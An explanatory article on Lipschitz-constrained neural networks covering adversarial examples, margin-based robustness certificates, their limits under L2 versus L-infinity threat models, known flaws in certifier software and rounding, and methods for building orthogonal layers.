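# Lipschitz-constrained neural networks: what they guarantee, what they do for training and generalisation, and where L_p robustness stops

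## What is a Lipschitz constraint, and why put one on a network?

A Lipschitz-constrained neural network has a limit on how much its output can change when its input changes by a given distance. Its designers fix this limit in advance, usually layer by layer, and it holds for every possible input. The constraint is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century mathematician at Bonn, who used the inequality behind it in work on Fourier series and differential equations. Most research on these networks concerns image classifiers, and much of it began as a response to a security problem.

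An image classifier computes a score for each possible class, such as "cat", "truck" or "ship", from the image's pixel values, and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores vary continuously with the pixels, but the prediction switches abruptly when a different class gets the highest score, and an attacker can search for the smallest change to the image that causes this.

### Adversarial examples

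In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) searched for such points in detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors classified each file by its keyword counts. The attack followed the gradient of the detector's score, the direction in which the score changes fastest. It could add keywords but not remove them, because removal tends to corrupt the file. Against a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, partly because their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files, so the search stalled. Many more attacks on neural networks succeeded when an extra term pulled the search towards legitimate files.

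In the same year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) independently reported the same weakness in image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input with a tiny, deliberately chosen change that makes the model misclassify it. Given an image x, the researchers searched for the smallest change r that made the network put x + r into a chosen wrong class. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was visually indistinguishable from the original. The networks included the well-known AlexNet, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs.

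Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits so strong that a person could hardly read them, and the network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. So good behaviour under typical disturbances is poor evidence of behaviour under the worst one, whose effect a Lipschitz bound limits.

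### What counts as a small change

To call a change small, one has to choose a distance. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel, add the squares, take the root. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. (Both belong to the L_p family, where a power p takes the place of the 2, and L-infinity is the limit as p grows.)

L2 and L-infinity distances can differ a lot. A 28-by-28-pixel digit image has 784 values, each between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of 0.28. Changing one pixel by 0.28 gives the same L2 distance but an L-infinity distance of 0.28, which is 28 times larger than before.

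The inputs within a given L_p distance of an image form an L_p ball around it. The L2 ball is round, while the L-infinity ball is a cube because every pixel value can rise or fall by the full distance at once.

A ball of this kind usually serves as the threat model, the set of changes the attacker is assumed able to make. In security work, the term also covers the attacker's goals and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a threat model is necessary because, without one, either no experiment could refute a claim that a defence works or any experiment could. For a Lipschitz network, the attacker's knowledge doesn't matter, because the proof covers every point in the ball, however the attacker finds it.

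### How far can a network stretch a distance?

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. In symbols, it is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3, while x² has none on the entire number line because it keeps getting steeper. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its constant is at most 1, meaning that any two outputs are no further apart than their inputs.

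A linear layer in a network multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b. The b cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W can multiply a vector's length.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches no vector by more than a factor of 3. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and (1, 0) to (2, 1), which is about 2.24 times as long. It leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The maximum is 3 because any vector is the sum of a piece of length a along (1, 1) and a piece of length b at right angles to it. The matrix triples the first piece and leaves the second unchanged, so the squared length goes from a² + b² to 9a² + b², which is at most 9(a² + b²).

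The factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of the matrix. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the Lipschitz constant of the linear layer in the L2 distance. Calculating it exactly for a big matrix takes a lot of computation, so practitioners use power iteration. They multiply a vector by the matrix and its transpose in turn, rescaling each time, until it settles into the direction the matrix stretches most. Starting from (1, 0), the successive stretch factors here are 2.24, 2.86 and 2.98. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), points out that the estimate approaches the true value from below. If one stops too early, the estimate is therefore too low to support a safety guarantee.

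Activation functions sit between the linear layers. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list the constants of other activations, and most are close to 1 or below it. But attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite constant over all inputs, because it multiplies parts of the input by each other, much as x² multiplies x by itself.

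### Why the bound is useless on an ordinary network

A rule for composition connects the layers to the whole. If g stretches distances by at most Lip(g), and f then stretches the result by at most Lip(f), the two together stretch by at most the product:

Lip(f∘g) ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g).

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a deep network's layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds for the individual layers of AlexNet. For its eight convolutional and fully connected layers, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Although none exceeds 11, their product is about 790,000.

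The bound gets much looser with depth. If a network has 50 layers, each with a constant of 1.5, the product is 1.5 to the power 50, or about 6 × 10⁸. Under this bound, changing one pixel by one grey level out of 255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, could move the output by as much as 2.5 million, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

A network's true Lipschitz constant can be far below the product of its layers' constants. One reason is that different layers can stretch different directions the most. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, the product bound is 100, but the two layers together leave the input unchanged. Activations can also switch a path off. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give the example of y = ReLU(1000x) followed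 by z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always zero and the true constant is 0. They also show that rescaling the weights of any ReLU network can make the product bound arbitrarily large without changing the function.

This makes it necessary to keep apart three quantities that people loosely call "the Lipschitz constant" of a network.

The true Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of distinct inputs. Computing it is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known that works for all networks.

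An upper bound is a number proven to be at least as large as the true constant. The product of layer constants takes the least computation, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as arguably the most popular bound for large networks. More careful methods use facts that the product doesn't account for, such as ReLU's slope always being between 0 and 1. On a small three-layer digit classifier, Kuang and colleagues got a product bound of 26.78, while a method based on semidefinite programming (a form of convex optimisation) gave 17.88 in nearly five minutes. Rescaling the neurons to minimise the product gave 21.94 in half a minute.

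A local constant is the most a function stretches distances near a given input. It can be far smaller than the global constant. For example, x² has no global constant, but between −1 and 1 it never stretches distances by more than a factor of 2. This advantage shrinks as the neighbourhood grows. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) reports simulations on single layers and whole networks in which the local bounds rise with the size of the perturbation and, for a layer, approach the spectral norm. A local bound also has to be recalculated for each input, while a global bound is calculated once for the whole network.

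The gap between the product bound and the steepest slope found by sampling varies widely between networks. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a classifier on two-dimensional points, where dense sampling is feasible. The steepest slope was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 among a million sampled points, tolerably close to the product bound of 389.1. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image network trained on ImageNet, the sampled slope and the product bound differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

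Sampling, though, can miss the worst case. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares a computed bound of 9.67 × 10¹² for GoogleNet, another image network, with a largest sampled ratio of 0.048. The true constant may be higher than 0.048, because adversarial examples lie in directions that casual sampling doesn't find. Khromov and Singh argue convincingly that slopes measured at data points track the network's behaviour near the data, but a guarantee needs an upper bound.

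The solution is to control the constant during training rather than measure it afterwards. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product is at most 1 for 50 layers or 500. How loose the bound is then depends partly on the network's design. Kuang and colleagues trained networks directly against the product bound, with an activation function chosen to keep it tight. For most of the bounds they tested, their classifiers fitted the data better than four more elaborate constructions did. Layers can also shrink distances too much. Fifty layers that each shrink distances to 0.9 of their length preserve only about 0.5% of any difference between inputs, and a function that barely responds to its input can't classify much. Much of the design work is therefore in building layers that stay at 1 without falling below it.

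### Tested robustness and proved robustness

Lipschitz networks are an alternative to defences that offer no proof of robustness. The best known such defence is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for perturbed inputs that raise the model's loss (its measure of error) and trains on them. The search is approximate, so a stronger one may later find harmful perturbations it missed. Defences like this are empirical, meaning that the evidence for them is that certain attacks failed.

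That evidence has often turned out to be misleading. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrates successful attacks on seven published defences. The same problem had already appeared in 2013 with PDF detectors, when a network looked robust because the search for an attack had stalled. Still, an empirical defence can be good. Brau and colleagues cite an adversarially trained model that correctly classifies 74% of images under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, though that figure is not certified.

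A certified defence supplies a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the prediction. There are several ways to get one:

- Formal verification checks a finished network with a solver. Doing this completely is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so large networks are out of reach without approximations.
- Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. It works with any base model, but it is slow and its guarantee holds only with high probability.
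- A Lipschitz-constrained network needs one ordinary run of the model, and the guarantee is deterministic.

In each case, the proof shows that the model's prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that a model that is confidently wrong about an image can receive a certificate that its wrong prediction will not change anywhere in the neighbourhood.

### What the constraint is supposed to buy, and the doubt about it

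Researchers claim three benefits for the constraint, and the first is robustness certificates that take little compute. If the scores can't change quickly as the input changes, a large lead of the top class over the runner-up guarantees a distance the input can move without changing the prediction.

Another reason to constrain a network is to keep training stable. Gradients pass backwards through the same layers, so the layers' stretch factors multiply again. Fifty layers that each stretch by 1.5 can inflate a gradient by a factor of about 6 × 10⁸. Capping each layer's factor at 1 prevents this, but gradients can still shrink towards zero.

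The last claim is that the constraint improves generalisation, bringing accuracy on new data closer to accuracy on the training data. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that penalising the layer bounds might help. Luo and colleagues review theory that puts an upper limit on the gap between training and test error, and this limit grows with the Lipschitz constant. Reducing the constant lowers the limit but doesn't necessarily narrow the gap, so this claim needs experiments more than the first one does.

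The central doubt about certificates is that they cover all inputs within some L_p distance, while people care about whether two images show the same thing. Szegedy and colleagues noted that images of the same object from two viewpoints can be far apart in pixel space. Brightening every pixel of a digit image by 0.1 doesn't change which digit it shows, but it moves the image an L2 distance of 2.8, compared with about 1.8 for a typical adversarial change in their digit experiments.

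Changes within the same distance limit can also affect an image's meaning differently. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues altered a "3" until their classifier labelled it "7", with a cap on the total change in grey level. One version of the attack produced an image that only weakly resembled a 7, while another, under the same cap, produced what looked like a mixture of the two digits. They had already written that the right distance depends on the application, and that for spam it might be the number of words a sender can alter before the message stops making sense. Photographs have no such simple count, so L_p distances serve as a substitute.

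## How does a margin become a certificate?

Once one accepts an L_p distance as the measure of a small change, the proof of robustness takes only a few lines. It uses two numbers. One is the margin M, the highest class score minus the second highest. The other is an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of the function that computes the scores. For the L2 distance, the theorem is:

If the margin at an input is M, no perturbation smaller than M / (√2 · L) changes the prediction.

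Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image a score of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is 1, so the network also predicts "cat" for every image within an L2 distance of about 0.71, which is the input's certified radius.

### Where the √2 comes from

To turn the cat into a dog, an attacker can lower the cat score, raise the dog score or do both. Suppose a perturbation δ lowers the cat score by a and raises the dog score by b, so that the gap between them shrinks by a + b. The scores together form a vector, and the Lipschitz bound limits how far the whole vector can move. The two changes therefore satisfy

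a² + b² ≤ L² · ‖δ‖².

For a fixed a² + b², a + b is largest when a and b are equal, because (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)². So a + b is at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. If ‖δ‖ is below M / (√2 · L), the gap shrinks by less than M and the cat score stays ahead. The same argument applies to every other class, because each starts at least M behind.

The factor is √2 because the two scores share one limit, so if the cat score falls by the full L · ‖δ‖, the dog score can't move at all. A cruder argument that lets each score move by L · ‖δ‖ on its own gives a factor of 2 and a radius of only 0.5 in the example. Brau and colleagues state the theorem for every L_p distance. For L-infinity the factor is 2, since all the scores can move by the full amount at once.

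The version with √2 comes from *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018). A year earlier, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) published what they describe as the first formal guarantee for individual inputs, in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They directly bounded the difference between two scores, which can shrink along the straight line from x to x + δ by no more than the line's length times the steepest slope along it. If the slope never exceeds K within a distance R of x, the prediction holds out to (score difference)/K or R, whichever is smaller, and one can choose R to make this distance as large as possible. For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere and the guarantee is exact.

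Bounding the difference between two scores directly can give a much larger radius, because scores often rise and fall together. Take a 1-Lipschitz network followed by a last layer with the row (0.8, 0.6) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "dog". The spectral norm of this layer is 1.4, so the certified radius under the general theorem is the margin divided by 1.4 × √2, or 1.98. But the difference between the rows, (0.2, −0.2), has length 0.28, so the gap between the two scores changes by at most 0.28 per unit of distance. Dividing the margin by 0.28 instead gives a radius seven times larger. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this form of the bound in their experiments.

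Hein and Andriushchenko also argued for local constants. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and steep only where the class changes, and a global constant depends only on the steep parts. In their experiments, local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than global ones, but they derived the neural-network bound only for a single hidden layer.

Later measurements suggest that the choice between a local and a global Lipschitz constant matters less than how loosely one bounds it. For an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their computed bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. That slope was only 1.13 times the steepest slope near the data. When they trained the network for large certified radii, the ratio of the bound to the steepest slope found anywhere fell to 1.42, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012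 to 1.02.

### A large margin can be worth very little

Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on a single CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of L2 size 0.07 reduces it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, so its margin is about 0.24 × √2 = 0.34. This is about a thirtieth of the ResNet's margin, yet the 1-Lipschitz network is provably stable at more than three times the distance at which the ResNet fails.

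The ResNet's margin falls by about 146 per unit of distance on the way to the boundary, while a 1-Lipschitz network's margin can't fall by more than 1.41 per unit. The attack also shows that the ResNet's Lipschitz constant is at least 103, because the theorem would have ruled out the attack if the constant were smaller.

A margin therefore gives a certified radius only if the Lipschitz constant is also known. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten, so the radius stays the same.

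### Stable, but not necessarily correct

On hard tasks, certified predictions are often wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, certified a CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.141. They could certify the predictions for 46.12% of test images, but only 35.95% were both certified and correct. The network's prediction was therefore provably stable but wrong for about one test image in ten. If an attacker has already pushed an image across the decision boundary, the new, wrong label may also be certified.

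A network that predicts "cat" for every input has an infinite certified radius everywhere, even where its prediction is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, which counts only correct predictions. On ten equally common classes, this network would score 10%.

An image without a certificate may or may not be robust. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked the same CIFAR-10 network and changed its prediction within the radius for at least 33.4% of test images. The remaining 20.5% had neither a certificate nor a successful attack. Murray takes this as a sign that the Lipschitz bound is loose for this network, which seems right, although stronger attacks might succeed on some of these images.

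### Why an L2 certificate does little against L-infinity attacks

A common attack limit on CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity distance of 8/255, which lets every value in the image change by 8 grey levels. These images have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If an attacker changes all of them by 8/255, the L2 distance is

√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

That is about seven times the radius of 0.24 in the example above, so the certificate doesn't apply to most of the perturbations this attacker can choose.

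The largest L-infinity ball inside an L2 ball of radius r around an image with n values has radius r/√n. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.24 gives an L-infinity radius of 0.0043, just over one grey level. For an L2 radius of 0.141, Murray gets 0.00254, which is less than one grey level, so the L-infinity ball contains no other 8-bit image. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness. Their median L2 radius of 1.02 on 28-by-28 images corresponds to 0.036 in L-infinity, while a slower method designed for L-infinity had certified 0.1 for more than 94% of examples with the same network design.

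L2 certificates do better against changes confined to a few pixels. An L2 distance of 1 allows a change of 255 grey levels in one pixel, 80 in each of ten pixels, or 8 in each of a thousand (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

For L-infinity attacks, one can bound the Lipschitz constant in the L-infinity distance instead. This is easier than in L2 for a linear layer, because the constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a sharper bound for whole networks. They replace every weight with its absolute value, multiply the matrices together and take the norm of the product. The result is never larger than the product of the layers' norms.

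### Other ways to get a proof

A certifier is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an allowed perturbation can change. It is complete if it also decides every case, by proving robustness or finding an allowed perturbation that changes the prediction. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Each neuron is either on or off, so the number of on-off patterns doubles with every added neuron. Lipschitz certification gives up completeness to avoid searching through these patterns.

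Bound propagation is also incomplete, but it is computed for each input separately, tracking the range of values each neuron can take as that input varies. If a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and a neuron computes 2x − 1, the result lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and between 0 and 0.2 after ReLU. If the top class's lowest possible score is still above every other class's highest, the prediction can't change. Better versions, such as DeepPoly, also track how the neurons depend on each other.

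Murray compared a Lipschitz certifier with a GPU implementation of DeepPoly on five image classifiers. The Lipschitz certifier took 2–16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, after a one-off calculation of 5–91 seconds per network. DeepPoly took 92–547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. Neither was always more precise. Leaving rounding errors aside, DeepPoly reached a certified robust accuracy of 41.26% on CIFAR-10, against 35.95% for the Lipschitz certifier. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, DeepPoly reached 49.43%, against 79.54% for the Lipschitz certifier. DeepPoly's task was easier, since it only had to cover the L-infinity ball inside each L2 ball. But the networks had been trained for Lipschitz certification, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better on networks in general.

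In randomised smoothing, the radius depends on how clearly one class wins the vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues use Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the top class has a probability p_A of winning each vote and the runner-up has p_B, the certified L2 radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 0.64.

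This turns out to be a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant too. When the input moves slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies mostly overlaps the old one, so the probabilities can't jump, however erratic the base model is. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) contains the exact result: for any base model, Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability is a Lipschitz function of the input, with constant 1/σ. If one treats these values as the class scores, each can move by at most ‖δ‖/σ and the margin by at most 2‖δ‖/σ. Dividing the margin by 2/σ gives the formula for R. (The factor is 2 rather than √2 because the result limits each score separately, not the whole vector of scores.)

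In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had got to work on ImageNet. Its guarantee is only probabilistic, because nobody can calculate p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network and they have to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that the sampling takes so much computation that researchers typically evaluate smoothing on 1% of the ImageNet validation images. More noise also lowers accuracy. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy on ImageNet was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

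### How certificates fail in software

The margin theorem guarantees a radius only if the value used for L is at least the true Lipschitz constant. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes the radius too large. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), a certifier that stopped at the first estimate, 2.24 instead of 3, would overstate every radius by 34%. Errors also multiply across layers. If the estimate for each of 50 layers is 1% too low, the radius comes out 65% too large.

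Tsuzuku and colleagues correct for this by adding an error term. They put the chance that the corrected result is still too low at less than one in a trillion when they use 128 random starting vectors.

Gram iteration avoids the problem by approaching the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix W with WᵀW, the product of its transpose and itself. Each round squares every singular value, so after a few rounds the largest is far greater than the rest. The method then takes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and undoes the squaring by taking roots. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the estimate is never too low. For the same matrix, with singular values 3 and 1, the successive estimates are 3.162, 3.009 and 3.00006.

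Stopping Gram iteration at any point therefore still gives a valid bound. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues introduced the method in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023). They found that it converged to within numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

Ordinary programming errors can do more damage. Tobler and colleagues examined the code of GloRo, a published Lipschitz certifier, and found three faults that an attacker could exploit:

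- During power iteration, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. In layers with very small weights, this made the estimated constant far too low.
- The program certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at every radius. Such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary, and an attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent.
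- For extremely small weights, rounding gave a Lipschitz constant of 0, which implies an infinite radius.

To exploit the first fault, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with no attempt at robustness. It reached 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially the same. GloRo gave the resulting network a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Among the 10,000 test images, they found 8,682 that GloRo had certified but that had adversarial examples within that radius. If someone published such a network online, users who checked it with GloRo would believe it was extremely robust.

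Tobler and colleagues reported the two bugs to the developers and wrote their own certifier, which uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. They proved the code correct with Dafny, a program verifier. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. On CIFAR-10, the certifier certified only 0.3 percentage points fewer images than GloRo.

Even this proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers, while actual networks round the result of every operation. Murray found that the verified certifier can issue false certificates, but for normally trained networks they occurred only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. A search among ordinary test images found none at the usual radii.

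An attacker who controls a network's weights can exploit rounding errors to produce false certificates. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. The network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same method produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. Rounding is a real weakness in a network downloaded from a stranger, though it matters little at these radii if one has trained the network oneself.

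Other kinds of certifier have the same problem. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) demonstrates rounding attacks inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and of a network checked by a prominent verifier. As a defence, it proposes interval arithmetic that rounds outwards, so that the true value lies between the computed limits. That protects the certifier's calculations, but the deployed network may still compute something different. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

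Murray solves this by calculating how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the ball and requiring a correspondingly larger margin. On MNIST this lowers certified robust accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% if the certifier also uses measurements from a more precise run of the network. In 64-bit arithmetic the rounding errors are so small that the stricter check doesn't lower certified robust accuracy on any of the networks.

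## How are networks built with a known Lipschitz constant?

The usual way to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant is to keep each layer's constant at or below 1. Brau and colleagues group the methods by where the designer imposes this limit, which can be in the training loss, in the formula for the weights, or in the optimiser. Most methods also try to make each weight matrix orthogonal, with all singular values equal to 1, so that the layers don't gradually shrink the differences between inputs.

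Another approach constrains the whole network at once. Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds than the product of the layers' constants, but during training the weights are also unknowns, which makes the constraint non-convex. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) change variables to make it convex again. The computation in each step grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Splitting the constraint into one small problem per layer takes much less computation, but the solution to each problem is the layer's squared spectral norm, so the resulting bound is again the product of the layers' constants.

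### A penalty in the loss

Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in 2017. For every weight matrix W, they add a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix and the norm is the Frobenius norm. The penalty is zero exactly when WᵀW = I, which for a square matrix means that W is orthogonal.

With β and the learning rate both set to ½, a gradient step on the penalty alone turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. A singular value of 3 would become −9 and then keep growing in magnitude, so one first rescales the matrix to a spectral norm of at most 1.

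During training, however, every update on the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality again, and there is only time for a few corrective steps. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, but nothing guarantees how close, so one still has to calculate a bound after training.

### Weights that satisfy the limit by construction

Instead of learning W directly, one can learn an unrestricted matrix θ and calculate W from it with a formula that keeps the spectral norm at 1 or below. Ordinary gradient descent then works on θ. After training one calculates W once and stores it, so a fully connected layer takes no longer to run than an ordinary one. These are the main formulas, with A = θ − θᵀ:

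| Method | Formula for W | Singular values of W | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ / ‖θ‖ | largest is 1 | power iteration |
| AOL | θD^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and holds the sum of absolute values in each row of θᵀθ | at most 1 | one matrix product |
| Björck | start from θ and repeat W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)) | approach 1 | two matrix products per round |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | all 1 | matrix inverse |
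| Exponential (SOC) | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | all 1 for the full series | one matrix product per term |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | all 1 | inverse matrix square root |
| Cholesky | θL⁻ᵀ, where θᵀθ = LLᵀ | all 1 | matrix factorisation |
| Block reflector (BRO) | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | all 1 | inverse of a smaller matrix |

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced for image generators, controls only the largest singular value. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1, and dividing the matrix by 3 reduces them to 1 and 1/3. Ten such layers in sequence would shrink differences in the weaker direction to less than 0.002% of their original size. Certification also requires a safer estimate of the norm than power iteration alone gives.

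AOL (almost-orthogonal Lipschitz) needs no iteration and keeps the layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1. For the same matrix, θᵀθ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), which both sum to 9, so AOL divides by √9 and gets the same result as spectral normalisation. If the columns of θ are at right angles, the rescaled matrix W is exactly orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that AOL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

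The Björck iteration applies the gradient step on the Parseval penalty repeatedly inside the network each time the network runs. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) found that about 15 rounds gave a close approximation but took too long for wide layers, so they used two or three rounds during training and 15 or more at the end.

The Cayley transform gives an exactly orthogonal matrix in one step. It starts from a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning one whose transpose is its own negative. In two dimensions, such a matrix A has rows (0, a) and (−a, 0). Then I − A has rows (1, −a) and (a, 1), and the inverse of I + A is the same matrix divided by 1 + a². Multiplying the two gives a matrix with rows

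(1 − a², −2a) / (1 + a²) and (2a, 1 − a²) / (1 + a²).

For a = ½ the rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). They have length 1 and are at right angles, so W is a rotation, by about 53 degrees. The same argument works for matrices of any size, because the transpose of I − A is I + A and the factors cancel in WᵀW. But the formula can't produce every orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions it never gives a reflection, and it approaches a rotation by 180 degrees only as a goes to infinity.

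The matrix exponential of the same A is a rotation by a radians, or 29 degrees for a = ½. In practice one has to truncate the series, so the result is only nearly orthogonal. Stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by 0.78%, which would compound to a factor of 1.47 over 50 layers.

Block reflectors do produce reflections. If θ has a single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves the perpendicular vector (2, −1) unchanged. With more columns, W reverses every vector in the space they span. θ needs fewer columns than rows, because a square invertible θ would give −I whatever its entries. Having fewer columns also makes the matrix to be inverted smaller.

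### Residual layers

Many modern networks use residual layers, which add a layer's input to its output: x + F(x). Even if F is 1-Lipschitz, the sum can stretch distances by a factor of 2, and 50 such layers by about 10¹⁵. The convex potential layer (CPL) avoids this by subtracting a particular kind of function:

f(x) = x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b).

The slope of each ReLU is 0 or 1, so the matrix of slopes of f is I − (2/‖θ‖²)θᵀDθ, where D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are 0 or 1. The subtracted matrix has eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so the whole matrix has eigenvalues between −1 and 1. Because the whole matrix is also symmetric, the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

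CPL requires the spectral norm of θ, which is usually estimated by power iteration. The related SLL layer avoids this by using a diagonal matrix D of row sums, like AOL's: f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b).

### Why convolutions are harder

Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. A convolution is a linear layer, but for a 32-by-32 image with 64 channels (values per pixel), its matrix has 4.3 billion entries, all determined by the 36,864 numbers in a 3-by-3 kernel. Inverting a matrix that large at every training step is infeasible.

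Constraining the kernel as if it were an ordinary matrix doesn't work either, because a convolution whose kernel has length 1 can still stretch distances. In one dimension, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, but the convolution turns a constant signal of 1s into 1.4s, so it stretches some distances by a factor of 1.4. It shrinks a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 to a fifth of its size.

One solution is to find formulas for kernels whose convolution is 1-Lipschitz. AOL has a formula of this kind, in which the row sums come from convolving the kernel with its own transpose. BCOP composes small orthogonal convolutions into a larger one. SOC takes the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution by applying the convolution repeatedly to the input and adding up the terms. There is no finished kernel to store, so SOC remains slow after training.

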